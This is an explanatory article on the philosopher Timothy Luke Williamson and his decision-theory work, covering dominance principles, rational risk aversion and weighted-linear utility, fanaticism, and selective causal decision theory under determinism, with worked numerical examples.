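# Timothy Luke Williamson: career and work in decision theory

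## Career, collaborators and the ideas his work starts from

Timothy Luke Williamson is an assistant professor of philosophy at Columbia University. He works mainly on decision theory, which Bradley describes in *Decision Theory* (2014) as the study of how people choose and how they should choose. Williamson works on the second question, asking what it is rational to do when you do not know how things will turn out.

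Most of his work is on three questions. The first is how cautious about risk a rational person may be. The second is how you should choose if the past and the laws of nature already settle what you will do. The third is whether preferences may rationally run in a circle, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He writes on his Columbia page that he is especially interested in debates that connect decision theory with other areas of philosophy. He lists free will, rational religious commitment and the nature of objective value among the subjects he has worked on.

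### Education and posts

Williamson took his PhD at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. According to an undated alumni article from his old school, TAS OAU's *Tim Williamson and the pursuit of Rationalism at Oxford*, he had studied at ANU since leaving school in 2011. His thesis, *Dominance in Decision Theory*, is dated October 2021 and has six chapters totalling about 80,000 words. He told the school that the chapters address questions such as how to respond rationally to risk. He said the models are abstract and draw on economics and psychology, but apply readily to the decisions of individuals, businesses and governments.

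He moved from Canberra to Oxford as a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute and St Cross College. According to the alumni article, the fellowship at the institute was to last four years and begin "in January", almost certainly January 2022 given the date of the thesis.

The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to work on open questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, impartially understood. It favoured projects that it thought ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce, and it tried to interest other academics in the same questions. It closed at the end of July 2025. Williamson's announced four-year fellowship, starting in January 2022, would have run past that date, so he cannot have served all of it there. His Columbia page lists his posts in order but does not date his move to New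 York.

The importance of Williamson's Oxford years is easily overstated. The institute's list of publications, which covers its staff and outside contributors to its working papers, includes nothing by him, and his papers concern the general theory of rational choice rather than philanthropy. But some of his colleagues worked on subjects close to his own. The list includes a group of papers on decision theory and ethics, several of them about fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, a tiny chance of some far greater good is better. Williamson cites one paper on the list, Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism, in his own work on risk. The list also includes a paper on risk and charitable giving by Lara Buchak, the philosopher whose theory of risk he has criticised at greatest length.

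### Collaborators and papers

Williamson has co-written much of his work, but in 2019, while still a doctoral student, he published a solo review of Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* in the journal *Metascience*. The review is titled "Decision theory (and a little of that human touch)". Bradley's definition of the field opens this section.

He has worked with Alexander Sandgren on determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Their first joint paper, "Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision", appeared online in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in June 2020. It concerns causal decision theory, the view that you should judge an act by what it would cause. Sandgren and Williamson propose a version, selective causal decision theory, that gives no weight to outcomes an act could produce only by breaking the laws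 of nature. They think the proposal also helps with compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if determinism is true. This connection brought Williamson's interest in free will into his published work.

Williamson and Sandgren returned to the subject in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. They took up a related complaint, that the standard form of causal decision theory is biased against endorsing deterministic claims, however confident you are in them.

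Williamson works on risk with Christopher Bottomley. In "Rational risk‐aversion: Good things come to those who weight" (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2024), they defend weighted-linear utility theory, in which each outcome has a weight as well as a utility.

In the thesis, Williamson also thanks his co-author Christoph Lernpaß and Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the ANU known for his work on probability. He approaches his third main subject, circular preferences, through a gamble called the Easy Lottery.

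### The other Timothy Williamson

Searches for these papers also turn up Timothy Williamson, a different, much better-known philosopher. He was born in Uppsala in 1955 and held the Wykeham chair of logic at Oxford from 2000 to 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Timothy Williamson* page. He is best known for *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), in which he treats knowledge as a kind of mental state rather than analysing it as true belief with something added. He has also written books on vagueness, the logic of possibility and necessity, and the methods of philosophy.

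The two Williamsons are easy to confuse for reasons beyond their name. Both have worked at Oxford, and if the younger one arrived in January 2022, they overlapped there for at least a year. The older Williamson has also been a visiting fellow at the ANU. Their subjects overlap too. The younger man's papers with Sandgren depend on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if you did something else. The older man has written a book on conditionals, *Suppose and Tell*, as well as papers on the logic of counterfactuals and one on the probability of an infinite run of heads. His essay collection *Good as Usual* is about norms, values and action, and the younger man's interests include objective value.

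The middle name is the best way to tell the two philosophers apart. The younger one signs his papers "Timothy Luke Williamson" or, on the preprint of the second paper with Sandgren, "Timothy L Williamson". Catalogues sometimes mix up the two. A search for the older man's name on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, returns 949 entries, including the *Metascience* review. Publication dates also help, since the younger Williamson was still at school before 2011.

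### Acts, states and expected utility

The title of the thesis refers to a simple way of comparing options. Decision theorists describe a choice by listing acts, states and outcomes. An act is something you can choose, a state is a way the parts of the world outside your control might be, and an outcome is what you get from a particular act in a particular state.

Suppose a trader must decide tonight what to sell at tomorrow's market. She can bring umbrellas, or she can bring ice cream and set up at either the back or the front of the market for the same fee. Her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4, so her credence in a dry day is 0.6. The numbers under each kind of weather are utilities, which measure how good she considers each outcome.

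| Act | Rain (credence 0.4) | Dry (credence 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Ice cream at the back | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Ice cream at the front | 0 | 12 | 7.2 |

The last column gives the average of each row, with each utility counted in proportion to the credence in its state. In symbols, where Cr(S) is the credence in state S and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in that state:

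EU(A) = Σ Cr(S) × u(A, S)

For umbrellas this is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view in the field, you should choose the act with the highest such average, so the trader should sell ice cream at the front. The advice depends on her credences. If she became more than 50 per cent confident of rain, umbrellas would have the highest average.

However, no change in the forecast could make the back of the market the best place to be. Ice cream at the back is exactly as good as ice cream at the front if it rains, and worse if it doesn't. You can see this without knowing how likely rain is or doing any arithmetic.

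### State-wise Dominance and its limits

That last piece of reasoning is an instance of State-wise Dominance: an act that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state, should be preferred. Expected utility theory implies the principle, with one small proviso. Subtract the expected utility of act B from that of act A and the result is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ Cr(S) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)]

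If A is never worse than B, no term in this sum is negative. If the chooser also gives credence above zero to some state in which A is better, at least one term is positive, so the sum is positive.

To apply the principle, you only need to rank two outcomes in each state. Unlike the theory, it requires no credences or utility numbers. People who disagree about how to weigh risks can therefore still agree about dominance, which makes it a useful test of a new theory. If a theory recommends ice cream at the back over ice cream at the front, most decision theorists will conclude that something is wrong with it.

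Stochastic dominance is one stronger dominance principle. It ranks options by their chances of good results, regardless of which states produce those results. For example, suppose one bet on a fair coin pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays $11 on tails and nothing on heads. Neither bet is at least as good as the other in every state, so State-wise Dominance does not rank them. But the second bet has the same chance of winning and a bigger prize, so by stochastic dominance you should prefer it. Because stochastic dominance settles more choices, it is also easier to doubt.

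Even the weaker kind of reasoning goes wrong if you apply it carelessly. A student might reason the night before an exam that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would rather have spent the evening out. If passing is worth 10 to her and the evening out is worth 1, going out gives her 11 if she passes and 1 if she fails, while studying gives her 10 or 0, so going out looks better either way. But her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. If it is 0.9 with study and 0.2 without, studying has an expected utility of 9 and going out only 3.

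The usual reply is that passing and failing are not proper states, because they are not outside her control. This is a good reply, but it means that State-wise Dominance is only as reliable as the list of states used to apply it, and people disagree about what counts as outside someone's control.

Williamson's overall claim in the thesis is that most dominance principles have exceptions but are useful within limits. This is more modest than treating them as axioms. On this view, anyone who objects that a theory violates a dominance principle must also show that the principle can be trusted in the case at hand.

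Determinism makes that harder to show. Suppose one state in a table is that the past and the laws of nature guarantee you will stay at home. The outcome listed for going out in that state could happen only if a law of nature were broken. If such an entry should count for nothing, as Sandgren and Williamson hold, then comparing two acts entry by entry gives weight to entries that should have none.

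If someone has circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities can represent them, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Expected utility theory therefore cannot be applied to her preferences. State-wise Dominance can, because it compares outcomes only two at a time, and it is one of the few principles a critic can still hold her to.

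The principle doesn't help, though, with the ordinary problem of caution. Suppose another stallholder has already taken the front of the market. The trader must choose between umbrellas, which bring at least 4 whatever the weather, and ice cream at the back, which brings 10 or nothing. Neither act dominates the other. Under expected utility theory, she must choose ice cream, because its expected utility is 6.0 and that of umbrellas is 5.6.

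Expected utility theory is compatible with some kinds of caution. If each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before, her utilities will reflect this, and she may turn down a gamble that would make her more money on average. But the numbers in the table are utilities, so they already reflect how much each outcome matters to her. If she still prefers umbrellas because she wants to be sure of a tolerable day, she is irrational according to the theory. Williamson and Bottomley think the theory therefore rules out preferences a reasonable person could have.

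## Rational risk aversion and the Betweenness principle

### The Allais gambles

The best-known preferences of this kind concern a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the first, you can have a million dollars for certain or take a small risk of getting nothing for a chance at five million. In the second, you will probably get nothing either way, and you choose between a chance of one million and a slightly smaller chance of five million.

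| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1m | Chance of $5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure Million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Small Risk | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Long Shot at $1m | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Long Shot at $5m | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people prefer the Sure Million to the Small Risk, and the Long Shot at $5m to the Long Shot at $1m, for reasons that sound sensible. It would be terrible to end up with nothing when you could have had a million for certain. But if you will probably get nothing anyway, an extra 1 per cent chance of winning seems to matter less than the bigger prize.

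Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Someone who prefers the Sure Million to the Small Risk must have utilities such that

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

If she also prefers the Long Shot at $5m, the same steps give

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

These two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so the contradiction remains even though the second million is worth less to most people than the first.

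Defenders of expected utility theory reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than ordinary bad luck, because you will regret your choice. If you count this as a separate outcome with a lower utility, the contradiction disappears. But people can have these preferences without expecting any regret. And if a theorist may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference conflicts with the theory, it will rule out very little. Williamson and Bottomley instead accept that the preferences are reasonable and conclude that the theory is too restrictive.

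### Buchak's theory

They were not the first philosophers to look for a more permissive theory. The leading alternative is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU), which she set out in 2013. To apply it, list the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. You are certain to get at least the worst outcome, so start with its utility. Then add each possible improvement in turn, multiplied by a function r of your chance of doing at least that well:

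REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of xₖ or better) × [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)], summed from k = 2 to n

The function r represents your attitude to risk. r(p) never decreases as the probability p increases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 1/2 chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4, so you are cautious.

The market trader must choose between umbrellas and ice cream. With r(p) = p², umbrellas are worth 4 + 0.4² × 4 = 4.64 and ice cream is worth 0 + 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, so she can now rationally choose umbrellas.

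REU also allows the Allais preferences. With the same r and utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for the three prizes, the Sure Million (0.800) is worth more than the Small Risk (0.786), but the Long Shot at $5m (0.0100) is worth more than the Long Shot at $1m (0.0097).

Williamson and Bottomley's main objection is that REU violates Betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two options, you are also indifferent to any random mixture of them. Suppose you can have either a utility of 0.25 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 1. With r(p) = p², the even chance is worth 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so you are indifferent. Now suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two you get. You then have a 75 per cent chance of at least 0.25 and a 25 per cent chance of 1, and the package is worth

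0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875.

You would be equally happy with either option, but you would give something up to stop the coin from choosing between them.

The same thing happens in the Allais case. Suppose a gamble called Ten in Eleven gives you ten chances in eleven of $5m and otherwise nothing. The Small Risk is equivalent to an 89 per cent chance of $1m and an 11 per cent chance of playing Ten in Eleven. With the numbers above, Ten in Eleven has an REU of (10/11)², or about 0.826, so you prefer it to a certain $1m, which has an REU of 0.8. But you also prefer the certain $1m to the Small Risk, even though the Small Risk would give you either $1m or a gamble you like better. Betweenness gets its name from the natural companion principle that a mixture of a better and a worse option should rank between them.

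### Is Betweenness a requirement of reason?

Williamson and Bottomley argue that Betweenness is a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked. The simplest case for it is that if a coin toss decides which of two gambles you get, and you value them equally, it is hard to see why you should pay to avoid the toss.

However, this argument resembles the usual one for Independence, a stronger principle that expected utility theory also satisfies, so it could support Independence as well. According to Independence, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with any third option. The Allais preferences violate Independence, so anyone who defends both those preferences and Betweenness needs a reason to accept Betweenness but reject Independence.

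When a coin decides between two options that you value equally, you can't be lucky or unlucky in how it lands. When it decides between one of them and a third, much worse option, a lot depends on how it lands. So a person who cares about risk plausibly has a reason to care about the second toss that doesn't apply to the first.

The best reply on Buchak's behalf is that you should judge a gamble as a whole. Before the toss, you have a single gamble with three possible outcomes, rather than either of two equally good things, and what matters is how those outcomes are spread. But the mixture in the example has an average utility of 0.375, halfway between the averages of the two options, and its outcomes are more spread out than the certain 0.25 but less than the even gamble. If you care about averages and spread, you might expect the mixture to have a middling value, yet REU ranks it below both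 options.

Buchak could answer that a compromise is sometimes worse than either extreme. Many people like hot tea and iced tea but not lukewarm tea. The mixture deprives you of certainty without giving you an even chance of the top prize, and perhaps it is reasonable to dislike that. This position is coherent, but it requires you to value certainty in itself, beyond the outcomes it guarantees. People who find the Allais preferences reasonable may already value certainty this way, so Buchak's case is strongest here.

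### Weighted-linear utility theory

Williamson and Bottomley's own proposal starts from weighted-linear utility theory (WLU), which the economist Chew Soo Hong developed. Each outcome has a utility u and a positive weight w, and the value of a gamble is

V = Σ p·w·u / Σ p·w

where p is the chance of each outcome. If all the weights are equal, they cancel out and V is the expected utility. If bad outcomes have larger weights than good ones, V is lower and you are averse to risk. A certain outcome always has its own utility as its value, because its weight appears on both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

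WLU satisfies Betweenness. Suppose gambles A and B both have value v, and write W(A) and W(B) for the bottoms of their fractions, so that the tops are v·W(A) and v·W(B). If you get A with chance t and B otherwise, the mixture is worth

[t·v·W(A) + (1 − t)·v·W(B)] / [t·W(A) + (1 − t)·W(B)] = v.

WLU also allows the Allais preferences. They arise, for example, if $0, $1m and $5m have utilities of 0, 0.88 and 1, and weights of 2, 1 and 1 (invented numbers).

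| Gamble | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure Million | 0.88 | 1 | 0.880 |
| Small Risk | 0.8832 | 1.01 | 0.874 |
| Long Shot at $1m | 0.0968 | 1.89 | 0.0512 |
| Long Shot at $5m | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0526 |

With these utilities, expected utility theory favours the Small Risk, by 0.8832 to 0.88. Doubling the weight of getting nothing reverses that preference but leaves the preference between the long shots unchanged. Any weight above about 1.36 for $0 has the same effect.

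But WLU has a drawback too. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, point out that it gives up a principle called homotheticity, which says that your preference between two options should stay the same if you mix each with the worst possible outcome in the same proportions.

Nobody with the Allais preferences can satisfy both homotheticity and Betweenness. The Long Shot at $1m is an 11 per cent chance of a certain million, and the Long Shot at $5m is an 11 per cent chance of playing Ten in Eleven. Homotheticity implies that if you prefer the Long Shot at $5m, you must prefer Ten in Eleven to a certain million. But Betweenness implies that if you prefer the Sure Million to the Small Risk, you must prefer a certain million to Ten in Eleven. In the examples above, REU with r(p) = p² satisfies homotheticity but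 violates Betweenness, and WLU does the opposite.

Whichever principle you give up, you will sometimes make a plan and then want to abandon it. Suppose you have an 11 per cent chance of being offered a choice between a million dollars and Ten in Eleven, and will otherwise get nothing. With the WLU numbers above, you plan to take Ten in Eleven, because the Long Shot at $5m is worth more than the Long Shot at $1m. But if the offer comes, you will prefer the million, because it is worth 0.88 and Ten in Eleven is worth 0.83.

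Under REU, you would have a similar change of heart if you were going to get a million dollars whenever the offer did not come. You would plan to take the million, but once the offer came you would want Ten in Eleven. A defender of WLU can say that the change of heart under WLU makes more sense, because the person has just escaped getting nothing and now has a million dollars to lose. In the REU case, you could have the million however the draw came out. This favours WLU, but the objection remains that a rational person should be able to stick to her plans.

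### What the weights mean

Economists can treat weights just as numbers that help fit people's choices. Williamson and Bottomley want a theory of how people should choose, so they offer what they call a new normative interpretation of WLU. Under such an interpretation, a weight has to represent something a reasonable person could care about.

You can think of a weight as the importance you give an outcome when you deliberate, apart from how good or bad it is. In the WLU example, the 1 per cent chance of nothing in the Small Risk makes up about 2 per cent of the total weight. You still believe that the chance is 1 per cent, but you let the possibility count for about twice as much as its probability alone would warrant. Someone else could agree with you about all the probabilities and utilities and still choose differently because her weights are different.

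But some weights are unacceptable. If you lower the weight of $5m to 0.8 and keep the other numbers the same, a 1 per cent chance of $1m, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.0044, and a 1 per cent chance of $5m is worth 0.0040. You would prefer the smaller prize at the same odds, which violates State-wise Dominance if both prizes depend on the same event.

To find the limit, suppose a gamble has value v and you replace one of its outcomes, x, with a better outcome, y. From the formula for V, the change raises the value of the gamble exactly when

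w(y) × [u(y) − v] > w(x) × [u(x) − v].

If this holds for every pair of outcomes and every value v that a gamble could have, WLU respects dominance. Both sides are linear in v, so if there is a worst and a best outcome, it is enough to check v at their utilities. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0, the check there is that w·u rises as outcomes improve. Great prizes can have less weight, as long as the weight doesn't fall fast enough to cancel out the gain in utility. The weights of 2, 1 and 1 pass both checks.

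### When the stakes matter

Williamson and Bottomley also object that neither expected utility theory nor REU lets your attitude to risk vary with the size of the stakes. Under both theories, you must treat risk alike in a bet over a few coins and in one over a fortune.

Suppose your present situation has a utility of 100, and you are offered an even chance of 99 or 101. With r(p) = p², this gamble has an REU of 99.5, a quarter of the way up from the worse outcome to the better one. An even chance of 0 or 200 has an REU of 50, which is also a quarter of the way up. The proportion is the same for both gambles because r depends only on probabilities, not on the size of the gamble. In expected utility theory, both gambles are worth 100, halfway between their outcomes.

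In WLU, you can give a weight of 3 to the disastrous outcome of 0 and a weight of 1 to everything else. The small gamble is then worth 100, so you are indifferent about taking it, while the large one is worth 50. Many people behave roughly like this, taking small bets freely but insuring their houses. The declining value of extra dollars cannot explain the difference in this example, because the numbers are already utilities.

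This feature has made WLU useful outside philosophy. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies WLU to charities that work on global health, animal welfare and the risk of human extinction. The report uses it to model donors who dislike the risk that their own money will do nothing or cause harm, and compares the results with those of a rank-based model like Buchak's.

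The two models often agree. Under both, even slight risk aversion makes the riskier projects to prevent extinction look worse than doing nothing. But the models treat stakes differently, which affects the results for campaigns to free hens from cages. These campaigns are good value in nearly every version of the analysis. They come out as harmful on balance only under WLU at the highest level of risk aversion tested, where a small chance of great harm outweighs the good they probably do. Rethink Priorities chose to apply the weights only to the difference that a donation makes. Bottomley and Williamson's theory does not require this, and a donor who cared about how the world goes overall could put different outcomes into the same formula.

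### Tiny chances of enormous goods

The report on charities opens with a choice between a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 against 9.9. The next question in the report is whether someone who would accept it for that reason would also accept a one in a hundred billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people, which also saves 12 on average.

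Someone who would accept such a bet at any odds, if the prize were big enough, accepts fanaticism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's defence of the view, formal theories of choice tend to imply fanaticism, and people have generally counted this against them. Expected utility theory implies it if utility has no upper limit. REU also implies it if r is positive for every positive probability. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and says common sense requires a more moderate view.

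Whether WLU is fanatical depends on the weights. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and a weight of w₀, and that weights never rise as prizes get bigger. A chance p of a prize X, with nothing otherwise, is worth

V = p·w(X)·u(X) / [p·w(X) + (1 − p)·w₀].

If w·u never exceeds some limit K, however large the prize, then V is at most p·K / [(1 − p)·w₀], which shrinks towards zero as p does. For any sure good, there is therefore some chance so small that no prize can make it worth taking, so WLU is not fanatical. If w·u has no limit, WLU is fanatical, because the denominator is never more than w₀. V is then at least p·w(X)·u(X) / w₀, and a big enough prize raises this above the value of any sure good.

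Weights can fall a long way as utility rises without removing fanaticism. If w = 1/√(1 + u), then w·u grows roughly as the square root of the utility, without limit. Counting each life saved as one unit of utility, the 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people is worth about 9.7, the 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200 is worth 0.35, and the tiny chance of saving 1.2 trillion is worth about 0.00001. You would turn down both long shots. But a one-in-a-million chance would still be better than saving one person for certain if it could save more than about a trillion lives. Under expected utility theory, a little over a million would be enough. This fits Rethink Priorities' verdict that neither WLU nor REU strictly eliminates fanaticism, even though WLU tends to count against long shots in practice.

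If the weights fall faster, as in w = 1/(1 + u), then w·u always stays below 1 and fanaticism disappears. But an even chance of saving a billion people, or any larger number, is then worth less than saving one person for certain. A gentler curve raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it. By the formula above, a 99 per cent chance of a prize is never worth more than 99·K/w₀, so if utility has no upper limit, some sure good is better than a 99 per cent chance of anything.

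This is an instance of a more general problem. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that "timid" theories, which reject long shots no matter how good the prize, tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. Under the assumptions here, WLU can be fanatical or timid depending on the weights, but no choice of weights avoids both.

Williamson has been close to this debate but not one of its main participants. His Columbia page mentions risk aversion but does not list fanaticism among his interests. Wilkinson, however, thanks him for comments on the defence of fanaticism. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also thanks a "Tim Williamson" for comments on a paper about risk and the long-term future. This is probably the younger Williamson, since most of the others Pettigrew thanks worked on such questions at the Global Priorities Institute.

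Pettigrew argues that theories that allow for risk aversion do not favour efforts to secure a long future for humanity, and sometimes favour hastening human extinction. He leaves open what we should conclude from this. WLU can have the same implication. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that humanity's future will be good, with a utility of 10, and 10 per cent confident that it will be terrible, with a utility of −50. Extinction has a utility of 0. The expected utility of the future is 9 − 5 = 4, so expected utility theory ranks it above extinction. But if WLU gives the terrible future a weight of 3 and the good one a weight of 1, the value of the future is (9 − 15) / (0.9 + 0.3) = −5, which is worse than extinction.

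*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replies to an argument of this kind that begins from REU. Even if we should be very averse to risk, it would not follow that we should hasten extinction, because working directly to reduce the dangers that humanity will face might be better. The reply works equally well for WLU. If you could cut the chance of the terrible future from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the future would be worth (9.9 − 1.5) / (0.99 + 0.03), or about 8.2, with the same cautious weights.

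## Causal decision theory when choices are determined

### Newcomb's Problem

REU and WLU are theories about how to combine probabilities with utilities. They leave open which probabilities to use when your choice gives you evidence about the world but has no effect on it. The standard example is Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

You are looking at a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box.

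| Act | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should judge an act by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that you perform it:

EDT value of A = Σ Cr(outcome given A) × u(outcome)

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment calculates the values, counting each dollar as one unit of utility. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. So under EDT you should one-box.

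Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of an act count, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box. If your credence that it is full is c, one-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever c is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. Causalists admit that one-boxers tend to leave richer, but point out that every one-boxer could have left with another $1,000.

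Williamson and Sandgren use David Lewis's version of CDT, in which the states are dependency hypotheses, or full statements of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do. Newcomb's Problem has two dependency hypotheses. One is "if I one-boxed I would get nothing, and if I two-boxed I would get $1,000", and the other is the same with $1,000,000 added to each prize. An act's value is its ordinary expected utility over these hypotheses. Because Lewis writes them as counterfactuals, his theory needs an account of what would happen if you acted differently, which determinism makes hard to give.

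### Betting on the Laws

Suppose you are a scientist finishing a paper on L, a deterministic system of laws. Your credence in L is just short of 1. In the conclusion you must either endorse L or deny it, and you care only about being right, which has a utility of 1. Being wrong has a utility of 0. Obviously you should endorse L. But Arif Ahmed, a philosopher and leading critic of CDT, argues that CDT permits you to deny it. Williamson and Sandgren set out his argument in three premises:

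1. If you would be right to endorse L, it follows that you would be right if you denied L.
2. So your credence that you would be right if you denied L must be at least as high as your credence that you would be right if you endorsed it.
3. CDT values each option at your credence that you would be right if you chose it. So CDT permits you to deny L.

Premise 2 is the rule of probability that a claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it. Premise 3 comes from putting utilities of 1 and 0 into the formula for expected utility. Premise 1 sounds absurd, but it follows from Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

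To find out what would happen if you did something else, Lewis looks at the most similar possible world in which you do it. That world matches ours until just before your choice, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, makes it diverge. The miracle is needed because two worlds that both obey L and match at one time match at all times.

Suppose you would be right to endorse L, and that you do endorse it. Then L is true. The nearest world in which you deny L has the same past as ours but a different present, so L must be false there, and you would be right to deny it. Suppose instead that you actually deny L. The nearest world in which you endorse L obeys L and shares our past. If L were also true here, the two worlds would match completely and you would be endorsing L. But you deny it, so L is false and you are right to deny it. Premise 1 therefore holds in both cases.

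Williamson and Sandgren argue that the standard account makes the laws "modally fragile", meaning that if L is true and you had acted differently, L would have been false. Lewis uses counterfactuals to represent what depends on your choice, so this counterfactual makes the laws appear to depend on it, although nobody in this debate thinks you can influence the laws.

CDT gives the right advice if one dependency hypothesis is that L is true, so endorsing it would be right and denying it wrong, and the only other is that L is false, so endorsing it would be wrong and denying it right. With a credence of 0.95 in L, endorsing is then worth 0.95 and denying 0.05. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to justify these hypotheses.

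### Impossible worlds or rigid designators

The first repair draws on work by Daniel Nolan, who thinks we sometimes need impossible worlds to make sense of counterfactuals. If the past and L determine that you endorse L, the closest world in which you deny it may be an impossible one, with the same past and laws as ours, where you deny L anyway. Since L is still true there, your denial is wrong.

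Williamson and Sandgren have to limit the impossibilities in the closest world. Otherwise that world might be one in which you both endorse L and deny it, and so are still right to endorse it. They therefore hold that, other things being equal, each extra impossibility makes a world less similar to ours.

The obvious drawback is that you have to believe in impossible worlds, or at least reason with them, and let some of them be closer to ours than any possible world in which you act differently. You also need to know how good these worlds are. Williamson and Sandgren value them by the outcomes that hold in them, but Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that we can't assign sensible utilities to inconsistent combinations of acts and states, even though they get a positive probability in the reasoning behind two-boxing.

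Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr propose a less exotic alternative that keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On their view, if you had denied L, some atoms would have been arranged slightly differently long ago. But a version of Ahmed's argument then applies to the past instead of the laws. Suppose you are certain of determinism and nearly certain that the universe was once in state H, and must endorse or deny H. If the past would have been different had you chosen differently, CDT permits you to deny H. Using impossible worlds avoids this problem because both the past and the laws stay fixed.

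The second repair uses only possible worlds but changes what the bet is about. When scientists argue about the laws, they mean the laws of this world, so the repair takes the bet to be on "L is true in the actual world". Here "the actual world" is a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing whichever possibility you are considering. If L is true in our world, your denial of L would still be wrong in a nearby world where making it breaks L, because the bet is still about our world.

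However, a critic can insist on the other reading. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a bet on the non-rigid L is not a genuine decision, because its dependency hypotheses would depend on what you did, so CDT gives no advice about it. They think this is a small loss, since it is unclear why anyone should want to bet on what the laws would be if she acted differently. The repair that uses impossible worlds doesn't need this restriction, because CDT then favours endorsing L on both readings. Williamson and Sandgren don't choose between the repairs. Having no advice about one contrived bet seems the smaller drawback, although it requires adding a condition to CDT that most of its defenders have never stated.

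### Betting on the Past

Both repairs leave another problem unsolved. Suppose a physicist tells you that L, if true, determines that you will not endorse it. Your credence in L and your utilities are unchanged, so CDT still favours endorsing L. But now you can't be right to endorse it, because if you do, L is false.

Ahmed's second challenge has the same structure. Let P be the proposition that the past and the actual laws are a particular way. You know that if P is true you are bound to take Bet 2, and if P is false you are bound to take Bet 1.

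| Act | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $1 |
| Bet 2 | $2 | −$10 |

You have no influence over P, and Bet 1 pays more in both columns, so CDT favours Bet 1, just as it favours two-boxing. But you can't win the $10, because if P is true you will take Bet 2. You will get $1 if you take Bet 1 and $2 if you take Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) describes the $1 as a loss in its prose but treats it as a gain in its table and calculations, though Bet 2 is the better choice either way.

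Their answer is selective causal decision theory (SDT), which has three steps:

1. For each act, set aside any state in which performing that act would break the laws of nature.
2. Adjust your credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Calculate the act's expected utility with the adjusted credences, and choose the act with the highest result. An act with no states left is not permissible.

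In symbols, U_R(A) = Σ Cr(K given that no state set aside for A is true) × u(outcome of A in K), where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. The states you set aside can differ from act to act, whereas under ordinary CDT you can ignore an outcome only if you give no credence to the whole state in which it occurs.

Sandgren and Williamson illustrate this with Simone, who is certain that determinism is true. She can bet on H, a proposition about the past, and her credence in H is 0.99. If H is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. But she knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. Under CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Under SDT, she sets aside the state in which H is true when she evaluates betting, so the bet is worth −$10. Refusing is worth $0, so she should refuse.

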